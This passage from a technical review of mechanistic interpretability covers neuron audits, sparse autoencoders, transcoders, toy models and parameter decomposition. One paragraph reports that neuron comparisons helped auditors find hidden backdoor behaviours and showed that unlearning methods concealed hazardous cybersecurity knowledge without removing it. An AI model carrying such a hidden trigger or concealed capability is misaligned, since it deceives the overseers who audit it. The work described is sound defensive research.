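The same researchers therefore looked at what the neurons in a circuit represent. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, RelP selected 257 neurons. The researchers chose 23 of these with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. In most of 50 such questions, changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of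 its capital. These interventions confirm the roles of the chosen neurons, but the other 234 neurons in the Dallas circuit remain largely unexplained.

### Audits in two Qwen models

Tigges and colleagues studied neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. For each token, they kept the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations in the experts the model had selected and set the rest to zero. This raised the loss by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

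One of the model's experts processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. inneratom-ai calculated that the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons when this shared expert is included. Ranking all the neurons together reduces the share kept to 12% for the same rise in loss. The model's activity is still sparse, but less sparse than originally reported.

Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and how later neurons use its output, then grouped cases with similar connections into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron, for example, mainly represents Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. Grouping cases by their connections can show that apparently unrelated texts involve the same computation, so a neuron with one role in this sense may still respond to texts that people would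 sort into several topics.

AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- A model that had read only the description could tell whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternatives were random texts.
- A model used the description to predict strong activations token by token. Replacing an ablated neuron with these predictions repaired 73% of the damage that the test could repair. If switching off a neuron raised the loss by 0.010, and the best possible replacement could undo 0.008 of that, the predictions would undo about 0.006.
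- The agents could write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The detection test is the easiest to pass. Random texts rarely mention Colorado, so the description "Colorado" would pass even if the neuron responded to all the mountain states. The repair test is more demanding because it depends on the size of each activation and the effect on the model's output. However, both this test and the synthetic texts concern strong activations.

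In a preliminary audit of a different model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these shares depend on the thresholds. For example, one neuron's strongest activations concern Donald Trump, while its weaker ones extend to MAGA hats and people connected with him. The shares also depend on whether, for instance, closely related idioms in two languages count as one thing.

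Researchers have to choose what counts as a weak activation. Suppose a neuron's largest activation is 20. A cutoff at half the maximum includes only activations above 10, whereas a cutoff at the 97th percentile might include activations of 1 if the neuron is usually silent. The second cutoff would probably make the neuron look more mixed. In the smaller samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of poles were not arbitrary mixtures at strong activations. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test the 90% estimate.

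### What a neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap focused on what neurons output. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fires for texts about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also for texts about who wrote the Gospel of John. The subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to produce "John". An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't include the name. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it promotes "John" by subtracting its output vector. Someone who read the vector with the wrong sign would also miss that the neuron promotes "John".

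Shone and Dunlap read the output vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which identifies the concepts that a direction in the residual stream represents. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates* that the J-lens averages Jacobians over many token positions, some of which have noisy gradients that corrupt the average. They developed a version that discards most of these positions and more reliably finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

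Shone and Dunlap base their figure of about 1% or fewer for cases in which a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once on these readings. A neuron always writes along the same vector, so the figure measures how often that vector combines unrelated concepts. It doesn't mean that 99% of neurons fire for only one reason. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

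Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, and these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. People can therefore partly interpret them, which is more encouraging than the earlier attempt to explain how Pythia looks up an athlete's sport, but the two projects set different standards. Recognising that the neurons concern related concepts doesn't explain how their outputs combine to give the right answer.

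*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) also looks for concepts in the weights, without running the model on any text. The method compares a neuron's weights with the directions of all the words in the vocabulary. If a neuron represents one concept, a few words match strongly and most barely match, so the distribution of match strengths has high kurtosis. When a neuron combines several concepts, the method separates them by rotating the neuron's weights to find directions with high kurtosis.

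If neurons have stable meanings, they should be useful in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what activates them and what they add to the residual stream, without further training. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the residual stream steered a model's behavior about as well as trained methods did.

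Comparing each neuron before and after further training also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors, such as a backdoor that responds to a trigger. When the researchers applied this comparison to models that others had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, most of the forgetting methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. These results show that people can use neurons they don't fully understand, since a detector only has to respond to the right texts often enough.

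### Strong and weak activations

A neuron can appear to respond to one feature or to many, depending on which activations researchers sample, as in some of the absolute-value networks of Elhage and colleagues. Suppose a neuron responds to its main feature with weight 1 and to 20 minor features with weight 0.2. All 21 features are equally common, have values between 0 and 1, and almost never occur together. Every activation above 0.2 then comes from the main feature, but about 95% of the neuron's firings come from the minor ones. Researchers would find one feature if they examined only the strongest activations, but many if they sampled firings at random.

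Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similar difference in Gemma 3 4B. They compared neurons with the features of a transcoder, a wider and sparser substitute trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input. They tested how easily a judge could distinguish the texts that activate different units. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when the texts came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the texts covered the whole range of activations.

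*Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested descriptions of neurons on a wider range of activations. GPT-4o-mini described each neuron, then used the description to decide which of 20 new examples activated it. Half of the examples activated the neuron, and these were sampled in proportion to activation strength. Neurons in a model designed to use only a few neurons at a time scored 0.866, 43% higher than those in an ordinary model with the same loss. The ordinary neurons therefore scored about 0.61, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The models and descriptions differ from those in the Qwen audits, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that the sampling method and the quality of the descriptions explain part of the improvement since 2023.

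It might not matter that weak activations are mixed if the model hardly uses them. The 2.9% rise in loss partly supports this, but loss falls slowly as models grow, so even a small increase can mean a noticeable loss of ability. Shabalin and Piotrowski went further and kept only the few dozen strongest activations in a layer. This made the model's predictions much worse, but after they trained a linear correction for the layer's output, the predictions were closer to the original model's than those of a model with a transcoder. The strong activations seem to carry most of the useful information, but the later layers still depend on something the weak ones supply.

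### Themes that can mislead

People can find a simple theme in a neuron's activations even when the neuron encodes something far more complex. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) showed this in an older language model, where the explanation of a neuron could change depending on which collection of texts was used to study it. The same illusion arose for linear combinations of activations, so directions that don't line up with a single neuron can also seem meaningful.

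This is partly because a collection of texts covers only a small part of the sentences people could write. The texts that lie furthest along any direction may therefore resemble each other, even if many other kinds of sentence would activate the neuron just as strongly. The geometry of BERT's embedding space also contributes, because the axes of an embedding space are not privileged and other directions may seem just as meaningful. The same need not be true of MLP neurons.

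A coherent theme is therefore weak evidence on its own, and so is a description that distinguishes the neuron's texts from random ones. Tigges and colleagues included random directions as baselines when they analysed neurons' roles. The small circuits provide another comparison. Circuits built from the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, which are also arbitrary directions, needed about 100 times as many units.

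Transcoders provide further evidence because their usual training includes no information about individual neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski nevertheless found that many transcoder features matched single neurons in both input and output directions. In the later layers of Gemma 3 4B, these features made up more than half of feature activations. They also reproduced nearly all of the transcoder's agreement with the original layer on how small input changes affect the output, though this agreement was only about 0.3, where 1 is perfect.

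The choice of texts remains a problem for all the audits. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that interpretability matters most when a model behaves unexpectedly, and proposes testing neuron descriptions on jailbreaks, system prompts, gibberish, tokens that make models malfunction, and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. The post also suggests judging an explanation by whether it predicts the model's behavior better than reading the prompt does. Ordinary text may not reveal how a neuron responds to an unusual prompt, just as one dataset did not reveal how the BERT neurons responded to another.

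### How readable neurons can share a code

Superposition concerns how many features a layer represents, and labelling its neurons doesn't show that number. In the six-neuron athlete network, each neuron covers an arbitrary group of four people. If the groups were instead "baseball players", "people born before 1950" and so on, every neuron would have a short, accurate label, and the combination of neurons could still identify each person. Ten yes-or-no properties can distinguish up to 1,024 people. This resembles Shone and Dunlap's description of facts as distributed but readable. Whether this arrangement is superposition depends partly on whether each person counts as a separate feature or only as a combination of properties.

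Features also differ in how often they occur and how much they matter. In the toy models, important features tend to get their own dimensions, while rarer or less important ones share dimensions. A large model could therefore have many neurons that each mainly represent one feature and still store thousands of rare features across combinations of neurons.

Two-word phrases may share neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 of them in Gemma 3 4B. For 75.6% of the phrases, the text that most strongly activated the best transcoder feature contained the phrase at the right place. For neurons, the figure was close to zero. Even so, the best neuron for each phrase separated texts with the phrase from texts without it very well, so it responded to the phrase but more strongly to something else. The neurons of Gemma 4 26B A4B, a larger mixture-of-experts model, matched 20.1% of the phrases.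 That model has many more neurons, so the result fits the idea that phrases share neurons because there are too few of them.

When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three mixed neurons in layer 22 were active, and the layer had no neuron dedicated to the colour. Transcoder features that combined two to four neurons represented red more cleanly. The texts that activated both a neuron and the matching feature also formed a separate group from the neuron's other texts. This looks much like a codeword, but it is a single case, and the researchers describe it as preliminary.

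There may be many more such combinations. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders twice from different random starting weights and counted the features that appeared both times. With 32,000 features, 9,800 reappeared, and 2,200 of these did not match any single neuron. With a million features, 22,000 reappeared, and about 11,500 did not match any single neuron. The number of unmatched features therefore grew about fivefold, though Shabalin and Piotrowski emphasise how many stable features are neurons. The unmatched features made up only about 3% of all feature activations in the larger transcoder, as one would expect if rare features share neurons. They could also be regular patterns in the text that the transcoder learned but the model doesn't use, and Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model represents the phrases and the colour.

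The audits do conflict with the toy models that share neurons most heavily. In the network that learned 100 functions with 50 neurons, each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 unrelated codewords, with similar weights for all of them, and contributed to all the corresponding outputs at once. Such a neuron would have no main role even at its strongest activations, and its output vector would combine about ten unrelated features. If most neurons in Qwen or Llama worked this way, both Cammarata's 90% and Shone and Dunlap's 1% would be far off. However, the J-lens reads vectors as concepts that people recognise, so it might miss a mixture of features that don't match such concepts.

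Heavy sharing of neurons between features is more plausible in the early layers. Transcoder features there rarely match single neurons, and Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest this may be because early neurons are more mixed. The combinations of neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found for phrases were also in the early layers. An average over a whole model can therefore hide layers where shared codes are common.

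## Using toy models to test interpretability tools

Because researchers know how a toy model works, they can also use it to test whether tools such as transcoders identify its mechanism correctly.

### From superposition to sparse autoencoders

The superposition model suggested a tool of its own. If a layer's activation vector h is a sum of a few directions from a large set, it should be possible to learn the set by searching for directions that rebuild every h from a few at a time. A sparse autoencoder does this with a hidden layer much wider than h. Researchers call its hidden units latents, which keeps them apart from the network's true features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used this form:

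z_j = ReLU(w_j · h + b_j)
ĥ = c + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + …
loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ Σ z_j |d_j|

The first line is the encoder, which computes how active each latent is. The second is the decoder, which rebuilds h from the latents' directions d_j. The loss, averaged over many inputs, penalises reconstruction error and activity. The activity penalty includes the length of d_j because training could otherwise lower the penalty by making z_j small and d_j long.

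Ideally, each d_j points along one feature's direction and z_j equals that feature's value. Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders with up to 34 million latents on the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and these explained at least 65% of the variance in the residual stream. Many latents had clear meanings, including one that represented the Golden Gate Bridge.

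But the loss rewards any sparse reconstruction, even if its directions are not the true ones. Suppose "animal" and "dog" have perpendicular directions of length one, and every text about a dog activates both with value 1. Two latents that match these directions incur a total penalty of 2λ. A single "dog" latent that writes the sum of both directions reconstructs h equally well, with a penalty of 1.41λ. The "animal" latent then does not activate on dogs, which is called absorption. If two features always occur together, the lower penalty favors merging them into a single latent.

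Splitting a feature doesn't increase the sparsity penalty either. If an autoencoder has one latent for French news and another for French poetry, only one of them fires at a time, so the penalty is the same as for a single French latent. Shi and colleagues note that an autoencoder can split features this way and still score well on the usual evaluations.

### Tests with known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated activations from 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. They gave four types of autoencoder the correct number of latents and the correct average number active. They counted a feature as found if a latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. When all features were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variance but found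 almost none of the features; BatchTopK, for example, found 3 of the 3,200.

The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9%. It keeps exactly 20 latents on every input, whereas BatchTopK keeps an average of 20 per input across a batch. Korznikov and colleagues think the stricter rule makes training less likely to settle on other directions.

They then varied how common the features were, from about 1 input in 16 to 1 in 300,000. All four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance, but TopK found only 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. The most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activity in this distribution, so an autoencoder can rebuild most of h while missing nearly all the rare features.

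This test may be harder than real use. In compressed sensing, the number of dimensions needed to recover k active features out of n is proportional to k log(n/k). For the toy data, with 20 of 3,200 features active, k log(n/k) is about 101, and the data had 100 dimensions. For the autoencoders that the same researchers trained on Gemma-2-2B, with 160 of 73,728 latents active, it is about 980, and that model has 2,304 dimensions. If the latents approximate the model's features, the toy data needed more than twice as many dimensions, relative to the number available, as Gemma-2-2B does.

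The toy features were also independent. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduced a larger benchmark whose features are correlated and arranged in hierarchies. The benchmark reproduces several faults seen on language models, including good reconstruction with poor latents. It also revealed a new fault in Matching Pursuit autoencoders, whose more flexible encoder improved reconstruction by fitting the interference between features without learning the features.

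Researchers can also use data with known features to check the benchmarks themselves. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes training autoencoders on a synthetic model with 16,384 known features, then checking whether standard benchmark scores rise and fall with two true measures of quality. The first is how closely the latents' directions match the features, and the second is how well each latent fires when its feature is active.

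### Random directions and untrained transformers

On real models, where the true features are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with ones whose training they had restricted. They froze the decoder's directions at random values in one version and froze the encoder in another. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points.

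The soft-frozen version performed close to the fully trained one. It scored 0.79 against 0.85 on explained variance and 0.88 against 0.90 on interpretability. The two scored about the same on causal editing, which tests whether editing latents can change one fact about a subject without changing others.

However, "nearly random" overstates how random these directions are. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any given direction perpendicular to the starting one. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude. The soft-frozen latents could therefore turn substantially towards real features.

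Full freezing reduced performance more. Explained variance fell to about 0.6, and the causal editing score fell from about 0.73 to around 0.6. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability. Sparse probing has the clearest problem. It measures how well the single best latent identifies a concept, such as a text's language, and a completely frozen decoder scored 0.70 in one comparison, the same as full training. With tens of thousands of latents, one will often fit the concept by chance.

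Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the model instead of the autoencoder. In larger Pythia models, latents from transformers with random weights were about as easy to describe as latents from trained ones. This is probably because text is already sparse, and a random network passes some of that structure on. When the researchers replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time it appeared, the interpretability scores dropped to near chance.

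In random networks, most latents fired on one or a few particular tokens at every depth, while in trained networks latents became less tied to single tokens in later layers. An average interpretability score does not show this difference.

### The right output from the wrong mechanism

A transcoder imitates a layer's computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder only describes activations, so a transcoder can also fail by computing the output differently from the layer. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) demonstrates this with a layer that computes absolute values exactly, using one ReLU neuron for each sign of each input. A transcoder trained on sparse random inputs finds the same solution, with one latent per neuron. Olah then made one input, r = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear in about 5% of the data. The transcoder learned a latent that recognises r and outputs r, even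 though the layer processes r the same way as any other input.

The sparsity penalty explains why. The honest solution needs three active latents for r, and the memorising latent needs one. The other latents must then stay silent on r, or the output would be too large. One set of weights that achieves this is:

- The memorising latent computes ReLU(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 − 2) and adds its value to the first three outputs.
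- The latent for positive x_1 reads x_1 − 0.6x_2 − 0.6x_3, which is negative on r. The latents for positive x_2 and x_3 do the same with the roles exchanged.
- The latent for negative x_1 adds its value to output 1 and subtracts 0.6 times its value from outputs 2 and 3, which cancels the false signals that a negative x_1 now causes there. The latents for negative x_2 and x_3 work likewise.

| First three inputs | Correct output | Transcoder's output |
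|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.6, 0, 0 |
| −0.6, 0, 0 | 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.6, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.4, 0.4, 0 |

The first three rows cover nearly all the training data if features are rare, so the transcoder's average error is tiny. Someone reading its latents would conclude that the layer had memorised r, and would make wrong predictions for inputs like those in the last two rows.

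In the fourth row, lowering x_1 slightly should change only the first output, but it changes all three. To correct this, Olah penalised the difference between the Jacobians of the layer and the transcoder. This removed the memorising latent, although some of the other latents remained slightly off.

Olah presents the note as preliminary and doesn't expect a perfect match to be the right goal for real models. If a layer spreads features over shared neurons, its Jacobian contains interference that a good explanation should leave out. Still, agreement between transcoders and the original layers in Gemma 3 4B is only about 0.3, low enough that their mechanisms could differ considerably.

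Cross-layer transcoders, whose latents read from one layer and write to all later ones, have more freedom to diverge from the network's own computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model of logical functions that these transcoders can replace a circuit of several steps with a sum of one-step circuits. For example, if a network computes "A and B" and then combines the result with C, the transcoder could go straight from the inputs to the answer and omit the intermediate step.

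### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition tries to avoid substitutes by dividing the network's own weights into components. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* sets three requirements: the components must add up to the original weights, the network should need only a few of them for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible.

In the network that stores five features in two dimensions, only the third column of W matters when only feature 3 is active. The correct components should therefore be five matrices, each containing one column of W and zeros elsewhere. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix, can find at most two components here. The new method found all five. The columns it found had an average cosine similarity of 0.998 to the true ones but were about 11% too short. The method also required a lot of computation and worked only for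 a narrow range of settings.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) made parameter decomposition more practical in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. Each component is a column vector multiplied by a row vector. For every input, small auxiliary networks estimate each component's importance g, between 0 and 1. Training multiplies each component by a random number between g and 1, requires the original network's output to stay the same, and penalises large values of g. Only components that the original network needs on that input should keep a high g. The method recovered the expected mechanisms in all the earlier toy models and in two harder ones.

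One of those toy models was the network that seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. Both methods found components for the individual functions, as the researchers had hoped. But Bhagat and colleagues later showed that the network's advantage came from its random embedding. The researchers had taken the expected answer from the task without first working out what the weights did, so this success is weaker evidence than the one on the five-feature network.

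In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) then applied a version of the method, VPD, to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. VPD replaces some of the random tests with a search for the most damaging way to remove supposedly unimportant components. This search catches, for instance, two components that cancel each other and so look unnecessary if they are always removed together.

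A toy example also motivated a change to the loss. In this example, 64 small circuits share layers of 21 neurons, and the matrices of eight circuits can add up to a single matrix of the permitted form. The earlier penalties did not favour separating them, so VPD also penalises components that are important on many inputs. The researchers had seen signs of the same problem in language models, where some components seemed to serve two unrelated functions.

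VPD described the language model with about 10,000 components, of which 205 were important for an average token. The loss was 2.72 with all components, compared with 2.71 for the original model, and between 2.94 and 3.02 with only the important ones. The original model had reached that level after roughly a tenth of its training. The decomposition held up moderately well against 20 steps of the damaging search but failed completely by 160. It needed fewer active parts than transcoders for the same loss, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers trained both on the same objective.

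Larger models have been harder. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, decomposed one weight matrix in each of three models and asked a judge to pick out the one text that didn't belong with a component's other texts. Guessing scores 0.20:

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Transcoder, treated as a decomposition | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
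| Cao and colleagues' method (ASPD) | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

ASPD ties each component to a latent of a sparse autoencoder and trains it to reproduce the output of its own matrix, while VPD learns mainly from the model's final output. The comparison comes from the developers of a rival method. ASPD also drops VPD's main safeguard against unfaithful explanations, the requirement that unimportant components be removable in any combination, and readable components don't replace that safeguard. As a partial check, Cao and colleagues applied ASPD to a circuit in GPT-2 small that other researchers had mapped. They found components for the known steps, and removing one pair of them from the weights suppressed the expected attention pattern.

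### What a pass or a fail is worth

An interpretability tool that fails on a toy model has a fault, but the conditions that cause it may not occur in practice. The conditions that produce Olah's memorising latent plausibly do, since they are only repeated data and a sparsity penalty.

A passing result is harder to interpret because the toy model may be built on the same assumptions as the tool. Synthetic activations are usually sparse sums of fixed directions, which is the form a sparse autoencoder fits. TopK's score of 99.9% also depended on being given the number of features and how many were active, and it fell to 43% when features differed in frequency. Changing the toy model's assumptions one at a time, or testing on toy models that the tool's developers did not use, is therefore more informative than repeating a success.

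A toy result is most useful when it leads to a measurement on a trained model. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) treats the superposition network as a circuit in which the matrix WᵀW connects every feature to every output. The task is to copy the input, so only the diagonal entries are useful. The other entries, such as the 0.31 between neighbours in a pentagon, are interference. In a version with a more complicated target, useful and interfering weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small weights would not separate them. A better criterion was how much the loss changed when each weight was removed, and the researchers could use it to test other criteria that need less computation.

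Turner and colleagues then applied that criterion to their one-layer transformer. The largest direct connection from the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows it in the training data, so the connection can only make predictions worse. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect on the output raised the loss by 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. The helpful connections that remained still outnumbered the original transformer's parameters.
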